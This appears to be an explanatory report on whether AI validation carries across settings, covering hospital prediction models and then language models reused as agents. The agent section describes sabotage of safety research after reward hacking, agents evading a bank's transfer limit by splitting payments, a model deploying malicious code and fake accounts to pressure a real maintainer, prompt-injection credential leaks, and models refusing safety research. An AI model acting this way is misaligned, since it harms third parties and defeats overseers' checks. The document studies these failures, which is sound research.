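Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 projects reuse software, 900 of them skip a new hazard analysis, and three projects end in disaster. If all three had skipped the analysis, skipping it would look like the cause. But even if the analysis made no difference at all, the chance that all three disasters would come from those 900 projects is about

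0.9³ ≈ 73%.

To learn whether the analysis helps, a researcher would need to know how many successful projects also skipped it, and no inquiry collects that information.

The cases do give good evidence for a narrower claim, that the setting can determine whether a function causes a disaster, because each includes a version of the function that did not cause one. Ariane 4 flew with the same type of unit and never had this failure, because its trajectory kept the horizontal bias within the limit. The software fault that killed patients on the Therac-25 only blew fuses on the Therac-20. The comparison is weaker for MCAS because Boeing changed the function as well as the aircraft. The tanker's clean record was also short, and in March 2019 the Air Force could report only that it had seen no unexpected activations during testing.

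## Whether accuracy measured at one site holds at another: evidence from hospitals

Hospital studies come closer than accident inquiries to showing how often reuse succeeds. One company's model may run in hundreds of hospitals with different patients, equipment and staff. The diseases involved, unlike airliner collisions, are also common enough for researchers to count the model's mistakes.

Most of these studies report the *AUC*, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The AUC does not depend on the score at which a hospital raises an alert.

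### A network that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network in Indiana. They trained one neural network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, then tested each on images not used to train it.

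| Trained on | AUC on new images from the same source | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | Mount Sinai 0.695, Indiana 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | NIH 0.717, Indiana 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | Indiana 0.815 |

The networks did clearly worse at other hospitals in three of the five comparisons. In the other two, both in Indiana, the drop was small enough to have been due to chance. But Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a real decline.

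The third network's score of 0.931 on the mixture of images from both sources is misleading. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone, about the same as the networks trained at a single source. It did better on the mixture because 34.2 per cent of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2 per cent of NIH's. A network that could tell the two hospitals' images apart could score well on the mixture by rating every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia, even if it had not learned to detect the disease.

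In the mixed test, about nine in ten X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about eight in ten without it came from NIH. If someone picks one of each at random, ranking by hospital puts them in the right order with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. In another 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26 of pairs, both images come from the same hospital and a coin toss is right half the time. The AUC is therefore about

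0.72 + 0.26 / 2 = 0.85.

Zech and colleagues got 0.861 when they ranked the images this way.

The researchers trained a network to identify the source of an X-ray, and it was right for more than 99.9 per cent of those from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right, but most parts of the image were enough on their own to identify the source. Another network could tell X-rays from Mount Sinai's wards from those from its emergency department every time. The wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and the researchers noticed the resulting differences only when they looked through the images afterwards.

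To test whether such clues did harm, the team built five training samples that differed mainly in how pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When the pneumonia rate was 5 per cent at both, the AUC was 0.739 at the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at NIH, the AUC was 0.899 at the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. Across all five samples, a higher AUC at the training hospitals went with a lower AUC in Indiana, although Indiana's few cases make its figures imprecise.

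A list of assumptions of use would probably not have included the metal marker, because nobody had intended the network to use it. A test at a third hospital revealed a problem before anyone knew its cause.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Thailand had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away to be checked for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness. The results could take ten weeks. Google had a system that detected the disease with more than 90 per cent accuracy and could in principle return a result within ten minutes. It had the European CE mark, which covered Thailand.

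*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how nurses used the system in 11 clinics, based on observations and interviews. Google had designed the system to reject poor photographs to avoid unreliable answers. But nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist on another day. Slow internet connections also caused delays, and one nurse reported screening only ten patients in two hours.

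An earlier Thai test, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), could not have revealed the rejection problem because all 25,326 stored images it used were good enough to grade.

The system was still accurate when it gave an answer. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The system caught 91.4 per cent of sight-threatening cases, while the specialists who checked its results caught 84.8 per cent. Both were right for about 95 per cent of patients without such disease.

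A screening programme can nevertheless miss more disease than its model does. Suppose, with invented figures, that the system rejects the images of a fifth of patients with the disease, and that half of those patients never get to a specialist. If specialists catch every case they see, the programme finds

0.8 × 91.4% + 0.2 × 50% = 83%

of cases, eight points fewer than the system's own accuracy suggests. The remedy in Thailand was a change of procedure. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that eye specialists began reviewing the rejected photographs alongside patients' records, instead of automatically sending every such patient to an ophthalmologist.

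### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, built a model that rates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed the model using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Hundreds of hospitals then adopted it.

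Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67 per cent), although it raised alerts for 6,971 stays. Only 843 of those stays, about 12 per cent, involved sepsis.

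Part of the gap comes from how the two analyses measured accuracy rather than from the move to a new hospital. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, co-author Karandeep Singh explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to official ones and left out scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. Epic had in effect measured an easier task, so some of the drop might have appeared at its original hospitals too.

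Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold and skipped the tuning that hospitals should do first, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would have reduced false alerts but missed more patients, and it could not have changed the AUC. Epic also pointed to 183 patients whom the model flagged and clinicians might otherwise have missed. Flagging them is a real benefit, but the model raised about 38 alerts for each such patient.

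Michigan's result did not hold at every hospital. Other outside tests of the first model gave AUCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

In 2022 Epic released a revised sepsis prediction model that each hospital could fine-tune on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for the model.

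| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerted patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of a reliable early score | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The revised model beat the original at all four sites, and its AUC was close to or above Epic's figures. But all four sites had fine-tuned it, so the study is not evidence of how well the model would have performed at a new site without tuning. Even after tuning, the thresholds did not transfer between sites. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its cases.

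Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the sepsis criteria during their first hour without a blood count, because the model gives no reliable score in that time. The 60 per cent of cases caught therefore does not cover all sepsis patients. Counting the excluded patients as missed would lower the share to 42 per cent at Michigan and 54 per cent at Emory, though an alert might not have helped many of them, since they were already ill when they arrived.

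### How often performance holds

Some models have done well in new hospitals. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke Health, in the emergency departments of a community health system and found AUCs from 0.906 to 0.960 at the four sites. In another study, which Zech and colleagues cite, networks that detect eye disease had AUCs from 0.889 to 0.983 at outside hospitals.

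*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* describes a systematic review of deep-learning models that researchers had tested on outside data. Most did worse on that data, and almost a quarter of the studies reported a fall of more than 0.10. A small decline is therefore usual, and one as large as that of Epic's first model is less common but not rare. The guide adds that only a minority of medical AI systems undergo outside tests, and nobody knows how the others would do.

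Sepsis Watch also moved from one emergency department to others, and sepsis may be easier to predict there than in patients already admitted. Wong and colleagues found that Epic's revised model did better at sites where more cases began in the emergency department, and they cite earlier evidence that sepsis is harder to predict when it develops during a hospital stay. The good results at Duke's new sites may not hold on a surgical ward, even one in the same building.

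### Patients, records and responses

A model can do worse at a new hospital because the patients differ, staff record data differently, or people respond differently to its alerts. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) explain that patients and measurement differ between sites and also change over time.

A different mix of patients can make alerts less useful even if the model is equally good at telling sick patients from well ones. Suppose a model catches 60 per cent of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10 per cent of patients without sepsis. Its alerts would be right 31 per cent of the time at Oregon's sepsis rate of 7.1 per cent, but only 12 per cent of the time at MetroHealth's rate of 2.2 per cent. An engineer could predict this change by reweighting, as with the haze on the freighter's routes.

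Reweighting does not work if the cases themselves are harder. According to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, Epic's first model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients, possibly because sepsis is hard to distinguish from other problems in very ill people. Stored records from the new hospital can reveal both effects if they contain enough cases and someone has identified them correctly.

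How a hospital records data affects both what a model receives and how researchers judge its accuracy. Scanners, photographs and the timing of blood tests affect what the model receives. Billing codes affect how researchers judge it, as do Mount Sinai's X-ray labels, which counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. Stored records show only some of these differences. Researchers can check blood-test delays if the hospital kept the times, but they cannot count bad photographs that somebody removed from the archive.

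Whether a model's alerts help patients depends on how staff respond to them. Two hospitals may receive equally accurate alerts, but nurses in one may examine the patient within minutes while staff in the other have learned to ignore the alerts. Testing the model on records from before it was introduced cannot detect this difference, because those records contain no responses to its alerts.

Once the alerts are live, they can also distort the records. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture and antibiotics and the patient's organs had deteriorated. An alert might prompt those orders for someone with failing organs but no infection, and the false alarm would then count as correct. Suppose 20 of 100 alerts are correct and ten of the other 80 are miscounted in this way. The measured accuracy rises from 20 to 30 per cent although the model is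 no better. The opposite can happen when early treatment prevents organ damage, because a useful alert then counts as false.

Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. They think the effect was limited, because sepsis rates stayed close to historical levels and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the older model.

| Cause of decline | Test on stored local records | Silent trial, with alerts hidden from staff | Live use |
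|---|---|---|---|
| Different patients | Detects it, given enough correctly labelled cases | Detects it | Detects it, but alerts may distort the labels |
| Different recording | Detects part of it | Detects most of it, including missing or late data | Detects it |
| Different responses | Cannot detect it | Cannot detect it | Detects it if someone records what staff do |

### Testing again at every hospital

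In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023), Youssef, Pencina and colleagues object to treating success on one or a few outside data sets as proof that a model is safe and reliable everywhere. Many models use facts about how a hospital works, such as how it delivers care, and these differ between hospitals. They write that one would have to wonder how a model that predicts readmissions could work equally well in California, North Carolina and Mumbai.

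They propose that each hospital do the following:

1. Test the model on its own stored records.
2. Run the model silently on live data and compare its output with what happened to the patients.
3. Fine-tune the model on data from the silent period.
4. Repeat the validation at intervals after the model goes live.

Because the third step changes the model, a hospital would need to hold back part of the data from the silent trial and test the new version on it. Youssef and colleagues also say that only recurring local validation can account for differences in how staff act on a model's output. Only the checks after launch can do this, because staff see no alerts during a silent trial.

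The proposal is based on the software industry's practice of routinely monitoring and retraining models in use. The evidence that such monitoring works is limited, given how widely it is used. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies and found that many proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them in realistic conditions or over long periods.

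Recent medical guidance has adopted much of the idea. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (September 2026) recommends testing a model on stored records, validating it locally and running a silent trial before live use at a single institution. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*, a 2025 review of heart-ultrasound models, describes growing calls for tests at each site and regular checks afterwards. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) introduced an international collaboration on the value of local evaluation. Wong and colleagues also advise hospitals to validate Epic's revised model on their own patients.

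Most of this guidance recommends local testing in addition to external validation. *From bedside to bench*, an article from June 2026, agrees that no tool is ever "fully validated" but still calls external validation essential for any tool meant for use beyond the place that developed it. That seems the better position, because a hospital choosing between two models has to decide before it has run either, and results from other hospitals can at least rule out a model that fails everywhere.

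### Whether a small hospital can do it

Small hospitals may have too few cases and nobody to analyse them. How serious this objection is depends on how large a decline the hospital needs to detect.

Suppose a sepsis model caught 80 per cent of cases at its first hospital, and a small hospital wants to know whether that has fallen to 60 per cent. It collects 35 confirmed cases and raises a concern if the model missed 12 or more. If the model still catches 80 per cent, it would miss seven on average, and the chance of 12 or more misses is about 3.5 per cent. If it now catches only 60 per cent, it would miss 14 on average, and the chance of 12 or more misses is about 80 per cent. Thirty-five is the smallest number of cases that gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall while keeping the chance of a false alarm below 5 per cent.

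For smaller declines, a standard approximation for the number of cases is

*n* ≈ [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(*s* × (1 − *s*))) / (0.8 − *s*)]²,

where *s* is the reduced share of cases that the model catches. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to the 5 per cent and 80 per cent. The table converts cases into patient visits, using the lowest and highest sepsis rates from the 2026 study.

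| Share caught falls from 80% to | Sepsis cases needed | Visits at a 7.1% sepsis rate | Visits at a 2.2% sepsis rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 35 | about 500 | about 1,600 |
| 70% | about 110 | about 1,500 | about 5,000 |
| 75% | about 420 | about 5,900 | about 19,000 |

Many small hospitals could therefore detect a collapse in performance within a year, but not a modest decline. The objection is also stronger for rare diseases. If a condition affects one patient in a thousand, a hospital would need about 35,000 visits to collect even the 35 cases.

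Staff time may be a harder limit than the number of patients. To count the cases the model missed, someone has to look for sepsis among patients who never triggered an alert. Applying an automatic definition to stored data reduces the work, but the results do not always match the judgment of a doctor who reads the whole record.

Small hospitals could pool their cases, but this can hide a problem at one hospital. If five hospitals contribute equally and the model has fallen to 60 per cent at one of them but averages 80 per cent at the other four, the combined figure is still 76 per cent.

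Repeating the test also makes a false alarm more likely. A hospital that collected 35 new cases every three months would run the test 20 times in five years. Even if the model never got worse, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 51 per cent. The hospital needs to decide beforehand how to respond to an alarm, for example by testing a second sample before anyone switches the model off.

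A hospital with too few cases for any of this can keep a person checking the model's work, as the Thai programme did when regional specialists read every image. The hospital could also compare the checker's readings with the model's answers, but the checking takes up the specialist time that the model was supposed to save.

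## Whether safe behaviour in chat holds when the same model acts as an agent

A sepsis model takes a patient's data and returns a score in every hospital that uses it, but a language model can be used for a completely different task without any change to its weights. A company whose assistant answers pharmacists' questions might connect the same model to the ordering system and patient records, then let it process prescriptions on its own. The company's only safety evidence may then be the developer's tests of how the model answers questions.

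### From answers to actions

If a model in chat wrongly tells a pharmacist that a patient needs 500 milligrams of a drug instead of 50, the pharmacist may notice the mistake before acting on it. The same model acting as an agent can enter the wrong dose in the record and print the label before the pharmacist sees the error.

An agent's task also runs over many steps. If a model does something unsafe in one step out of 200, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe step in a 50-step task is

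1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 22%.

Real steps are not independent, because a model that misunderstands its task early on may build on the misunderstanding until the end.

Agents read a lot of material from third parties, such as emails, web pages and shared files. Some of it may contain instructions, which the model has to distinguish from the user's. There may also be no one checking each step, since the company probably built the agent to save that time.

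These changes can make the same behaviour more dangerous, as the systems view predicts. The experiments in this section mostly test whether the behaviour itself changes, so that a model uses tools to do what it would refuse or advise against in chat.

### Safety training that worked only in chat

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic described a clear case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). Reward hacking means earning a high score in training without doing the task, for example by making a program's tests appear to pass. The researchers gave a model documents describing such tricks, then trained it on real coding tasks where the tricks worked.

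The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to, such as pretending to share its developers' aims and cooperating with malicious users. When the researchers used it as a coding agent on a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of runs.

They then applied standard safety training, which rewards good answers to ordinary chat prompts. Afterwards, the model behaved well on chat-like tests but remained misaligned on agentic tasks. A developer who tested it only in chat would have concluded that the training had worked. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, cites the result as a sign that safety may not transfer between ways of using a model.

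The study can't show how often released models have this gap, because the researchers set out to produce a misaligned model. But more varied safety training reduced the problem, which suggests that a model trained for safety only in conversations may not learn to behave well elsewhere.

Safety training on agentic tasks seems to survive later training for helpfulness. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained models to avoid harmful actions on ToolEmu, a benchmark of tasks with tools, then trained them to be more helpful. Most of the safety gain remained. Because the safety training was itself agentic, this is not evidence that safe behaviour carries over from chat to agentic tasks.

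Across all the training combinations, safer models tended to be less helpful, and a linear fit between the two measures accounted for 77 per cent of the variation. Training for both at once produced a model that fell on the same line, even though the training data contained responses that were both safe and helpful.

Companies often fine-tune a chat model before using it as an agent, which changes the model as well as the setting. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five models on harmless web-browsing or coding tasks. All five then completed harmful tasks more often. The table gives three of the results, before and after fine-tuning.

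| Model and type of task | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 2% → 22% | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, web | 3% → 7% | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 51% → 84% | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% |

After fine-tuning, Llama and Gemini refused harmful tasks less often. Qwen refused slightly more often but completed four times as many harmful tasks as before. Before fine-tuning, it had neither refused nor completed about 83 per cent of the harmful tasks, so it had probably seemed safe mostly because it wasn't able to do them.

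### The same request with and without tools

Measuring the effect of tools alone requires keeping the model and the request the same. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tried this in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, using a simulated bank whose rules allowed at most $1,000 per transfer and prohibited splitting a larger sum into smaller payments. They gave Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B the same requests and rules, once as chatbots and once with a tool that could move money.

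Some requests were plain, while others described the transfer as an internal adjustment, required arithmetic, claimed special authority or described an emergency. The model committed a violation in text if it gave advice that broke the rules, and with tools if it made or attempted a forbidden transfer.

| Kind of request | Llama, text only | Llama, with tools | Mistral, text only | Mistral, with tools |
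|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Ambiguous wording | 0% | 85% | 0% | 76% |
| Needs arithmetic | 0% | 82% | 18% | 57% |
| Claims authority | 0% | 44% | 2% | 26% |
| Emergency | 0% | 12% | 18% | 18% |

Violations rose in eight of the ten comparisons, often steeply. Yu and colleagues' results show that Mistral was not perfectly compliant in text, although their summary says both models were. Mistral did equally poorly in emergencies with and without tools.

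The comparison is also imperfect because a chatbot only has to state the rule, while an agent has to finish a task without breaking it. In one example, a model without tools refused to send $2,000 because of the limit, but with a payment tool it sent two payments of $1,000. Its refusal in chat was a poor guide to what it did with the tool. It may have known the rule against splitting payments and ignored it, or failed to apply the rule once it was planning them.

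The experiment covered one task and two models that are old by current standards, so it gives no reason to expect a rate of 85 per cent from a newer system. A more durable lesson is to count attempted violations as well as completed ones. When the simulated bank blocked forbidden transfers, Llama still attempted them in 82 per cent of the arithmetic cases. A bank that recorded only completed transfers would have recorded no failures. This is another masked failure, like the software fault that only blew fuses on the Therac-20, and it would become visible if someone moved the agent to a bank with weaker controls.

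A model can also refuse a harmful request in its text while carrying it out through tool calls, as happened in an experiment cited in *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A tester who read only the text would have marked the response as safe.

### When the scaffold changes the question

Gringras ran a much larger comparison, with six leading models and 60,112 scored evaluations. The models answered questions from four benchmarks, either directly or through a scaffold. The benchmarks measured social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

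The ReAct scaffold has a model alternate between reasoning and acting, and another scaffold uses several instances of the model. Each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 percentage points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for treating two results as equivalent. The third scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, gives them to separate "workers" and combines their answers. It lowered the average by 7.3 points, or about one extra failure for every 14 questions.

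The apparent drop in safety under map-reduce may partly reflect a change in the questions. Many were multiple choice, and splitting them up usually removed the options. In a sample of 150 questions sent for splitting, 75 contained marked options, but no more than five of the inputs to any one worker did. The workers therefore answered an open question, and a final step had to match their answers to options they had not been given.

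Answer format affects scores a lot even without a scaffold. When models answered the same questions in their own words instead of by multiple choice, they scored 19.6 points higher on sycophancy and 4.8 points higher on bias, but 9.2 points lower on a test of general knowledge. Gringras had to score the two formats differently, using a program to extract the chosen option and a language model to judge the free text, so some of the difference may come from the scoring.

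A further test separated the effect of the format from that of the scaffold. Its scaffold gave the whole question to three workers and combined their answers. Each figure below is the number of good answers out of 1,100.

| | Direct | Through the scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 772 | 772 |
| Free text | 843 | 837 |

The scaffold changed at most six answers, while the format changed at least 65. A tester who compares a multiple-choice score from chat with free-text answers from an agent could therefore mistake a change of format for a change in safety. The change of format doesn't fully explain the map-reduce result, though, because map-reduce workers see only part of the question.

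The averages also hide large differences between models. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The average change is only +1.0, so a company that relied on it could wrongly expect almost no effect on either model. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test. A single combined safety score was of uncertain value because its estimated reliability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect.

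One reason for caution is that Gringras used Opus 4.6 to build most of the testing software, although the map-reduce result held without that model. A more important one is that the benchmarks consist of questions, so bad answers didn't lead to files being deleted or money being moved. The small average effects of two scaffolds are therefore good evidence that a model's answers stay much the same when it is wrapped in more software, but little evidence of what the same model would do with a payment tool.

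### Calling an attack harmful and carrying it out

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether models could break into a simulated computer network. During the test, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards.

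In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then looked for the cause. On long tasks, software regularly summarises an agent's earlier work, and the agent continues from the summary. The original summaries called real people "personas", which suggested that these people were part of the exercise. The team replaced such terms with neutral ones and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test.

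The team gave the model each edited summary and either let it continue its task, with every tool response simulated, or asked it directly about the attack. The model had the same facts in both cases, so this comes close to comparing a chat answer with an agent's action.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. With all 16, it still prepared or attempted the attack in all 25 runs. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it did so in 3 of 25 runs. Such instructions would normally come from the user or the developer, and a model might give those more weight than its own notes.

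Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in this comparison often continued the attack in circumstances where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. The result depended on the wording of the question. When the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, it found a clear mismatch between answers and actions in three models.

The models' written reasoning explicitly considered harm to real people or systems in between 11 and 57 per cent of the attacking runs, depending on the model. Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers' projects do. All the clearly invalid reasons the team found supported carrying on with the task. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded completing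 tasks too strongly, but they didn't have enough information about the training to confirm it.

Eight models also went through 100 other simulated scenarios, each with a stated target that the model was allowed to attack. The table shows how often the models tried to deliver malicious code to someone other than that target, and the main reason that appeared in their written reasoning when they did not.

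| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
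| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would not work. GPT-5.5's result might therefore not hold where an attack was easier.

Even the better of the two zero results doesn't rule out failures. By the formula used earlier for failure-free records, 300 runs without a failure support an upper bound of 1 per cent on the failure rate. But the team ran each of the 100 scenarios three times. If repeats of a scenario always ended the same way, only 100 runs would count and the bound would be 3 per cent.

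The results are harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of its runs. The newer Claude models did so much more often, and they may have behaved well because they recognised the test. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it thought nobody could be hurt. The comparison between Mythos 5's answers and its actions is more reliable, because both started from the same summaries and the model seldom mentioned alignment tests.

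### Whether refusal training is the wrong tool

Some researchers conclude from such failures that developers have been training agents for the wrong thing. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, call it a "category error" to make agents safe by teaching them to refuse. In outline, they argue:

1. The harm in a text is in the text itself, so a model can learn to recognise and withhold it.
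2. The harm in an action depends on whether the action exceeds the authority that the user granted, and on whose instruction it follows.
3. Neither fact is in the text that the model reads or writes.
4. Therefore, no training of the model can make its actions safe, and a check outside the model has to limit them.

A command to delete a patient's record looks the same whether the request came from a pharmacist or a stranger's email, so a safety check has to compare the action with what the user authorized. An action *a* passes if auth(*a*) ⊆ *A*, where auth(*a*) is the authority the action uses and *A* is the authority the user granted. This check is based on the principle of *least privilege*. A refusal rate cannot measure whether an agent follows this principle, because the agent may do a permitted task with far more access than the task needs. For example, a pharmacy agent that opens every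 patient's file to answer a question about one patient exceeds its authority, even though it completes the task and refuses nothing.

Li and Zhao support the argument with three lines of evidence. The first is that models trained to reject planted instructions in single prompts seem to learn to recognise suspicious wording instead of intent. One word associated with attacks raised false refusals by up to 50 per cent.

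The second concerns the same training in agents. Trained models failed at the first step of 47 to 77 per cent of harmless tasks, compared with 3 per cent for the untrained model. They also remained vulnerable to attacks that lacked the familiar wording. One trained model deleted accounts in 78 per cent of cases where retrieved material contained an instruction to do so, whereas the untrained model refused.

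The third concerns ordinary use of leading models without such training. They used only the access they needed from start to finish in under 15 per cent of requests. They usually erred by taking more authority than they needed, and they declined to choose a tool in under 1.5 per cent of cases.

The first two lines are about defences against planted instructions, so they are narrower than the general claim about refusal training. The first premise also draws too sharp a contrast. The harm in Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing email comes from the page it links to, so the context can be missing in chat too.

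The best reply to Li and Zhao is that the third premise is often false. In AISI's scenarios, the model could read which target it was allowed to attack. Several models declined to go further because they recognised that other targets were outside the task. Mythos 5 could give the right answer when asked but lacked the disposition to act on it, and training can change that disposition. In Plaut's experiment, training the model alone also changed how safely agents acted.

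Wei and colleagues' results support this reply. They ran five models in the same assistant software, with access to simulated files and email, on 120 work scenarios in which a third party had planted harmful instructions. The models carried out the intended harm in 40 to 75 per cent of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best and never passed on login credentials or took a destructive action, while GPT-5.1 did each in at least 60 per cent of the relevant cases. Since the software was the same, the difference must come largely from the models.

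The zeros are encouraging but come from few cases. If the 120 scenarios were divided evenly among the five kinds of harm, each zero would come from 24 scenarios, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 12 per cent. Sonnet 4.6 also leaked data in 65 per cent of the cases designed to make it do so. Wei and colleagues refined their scenarios until they worked against leading models, so these rates are a poor guide to how often an agent would fail in ordinary use.

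The reply shows that training can make actions safer, but not that training is enough, since Mythos 5 still broke an explicit ban in 3 of 25 runs. Li and Zhao's practical advice therefore still holds. If the institute's test network had been cut off from the internet, Mythos 5 could not have reached the maintainer, whatever it believed about the exercise.

But Li and Zhao go further and suggest that external checks are a reason to remove defences from the model. That seems unwise, because a check enforces only the limits that somebody has written down. A check that looks at one transfer at a time would allow both of the $1,000 payments, for example, because each is within the limit. The bank could add up recent transfers, but the model might then find another way around the limit that nobody anticipated. Li and Zhao themselves list stating a user's authority for open-ended tasks as an unsolved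 problem.

### What held, what failed and what depended on the model

The models' understanding of the rules carried over from chat to agent tasks better than their compliance did. Llama 3.1 could state the transfer limit and Mythos 5 could recognise a harmful attack, but neither reliably acted on this. A company that reuses a chat model as an agent can therefore treat a good chat score as evidence that the model understands a rule, but not that it will follow the rule through a long task.

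General question-answering behaviour held up fairly well on average when the scaffold passed on the whole question. Models have also sometimes behaved well when researchers tested them directly as agents. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues used four leading models as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. Two of the models often refused to take part in that research, which is safe in one sense but of little use to the laboratory. The team tested the models in the role they would have, so the result does not depend on safe behaviour carrying over from chat.

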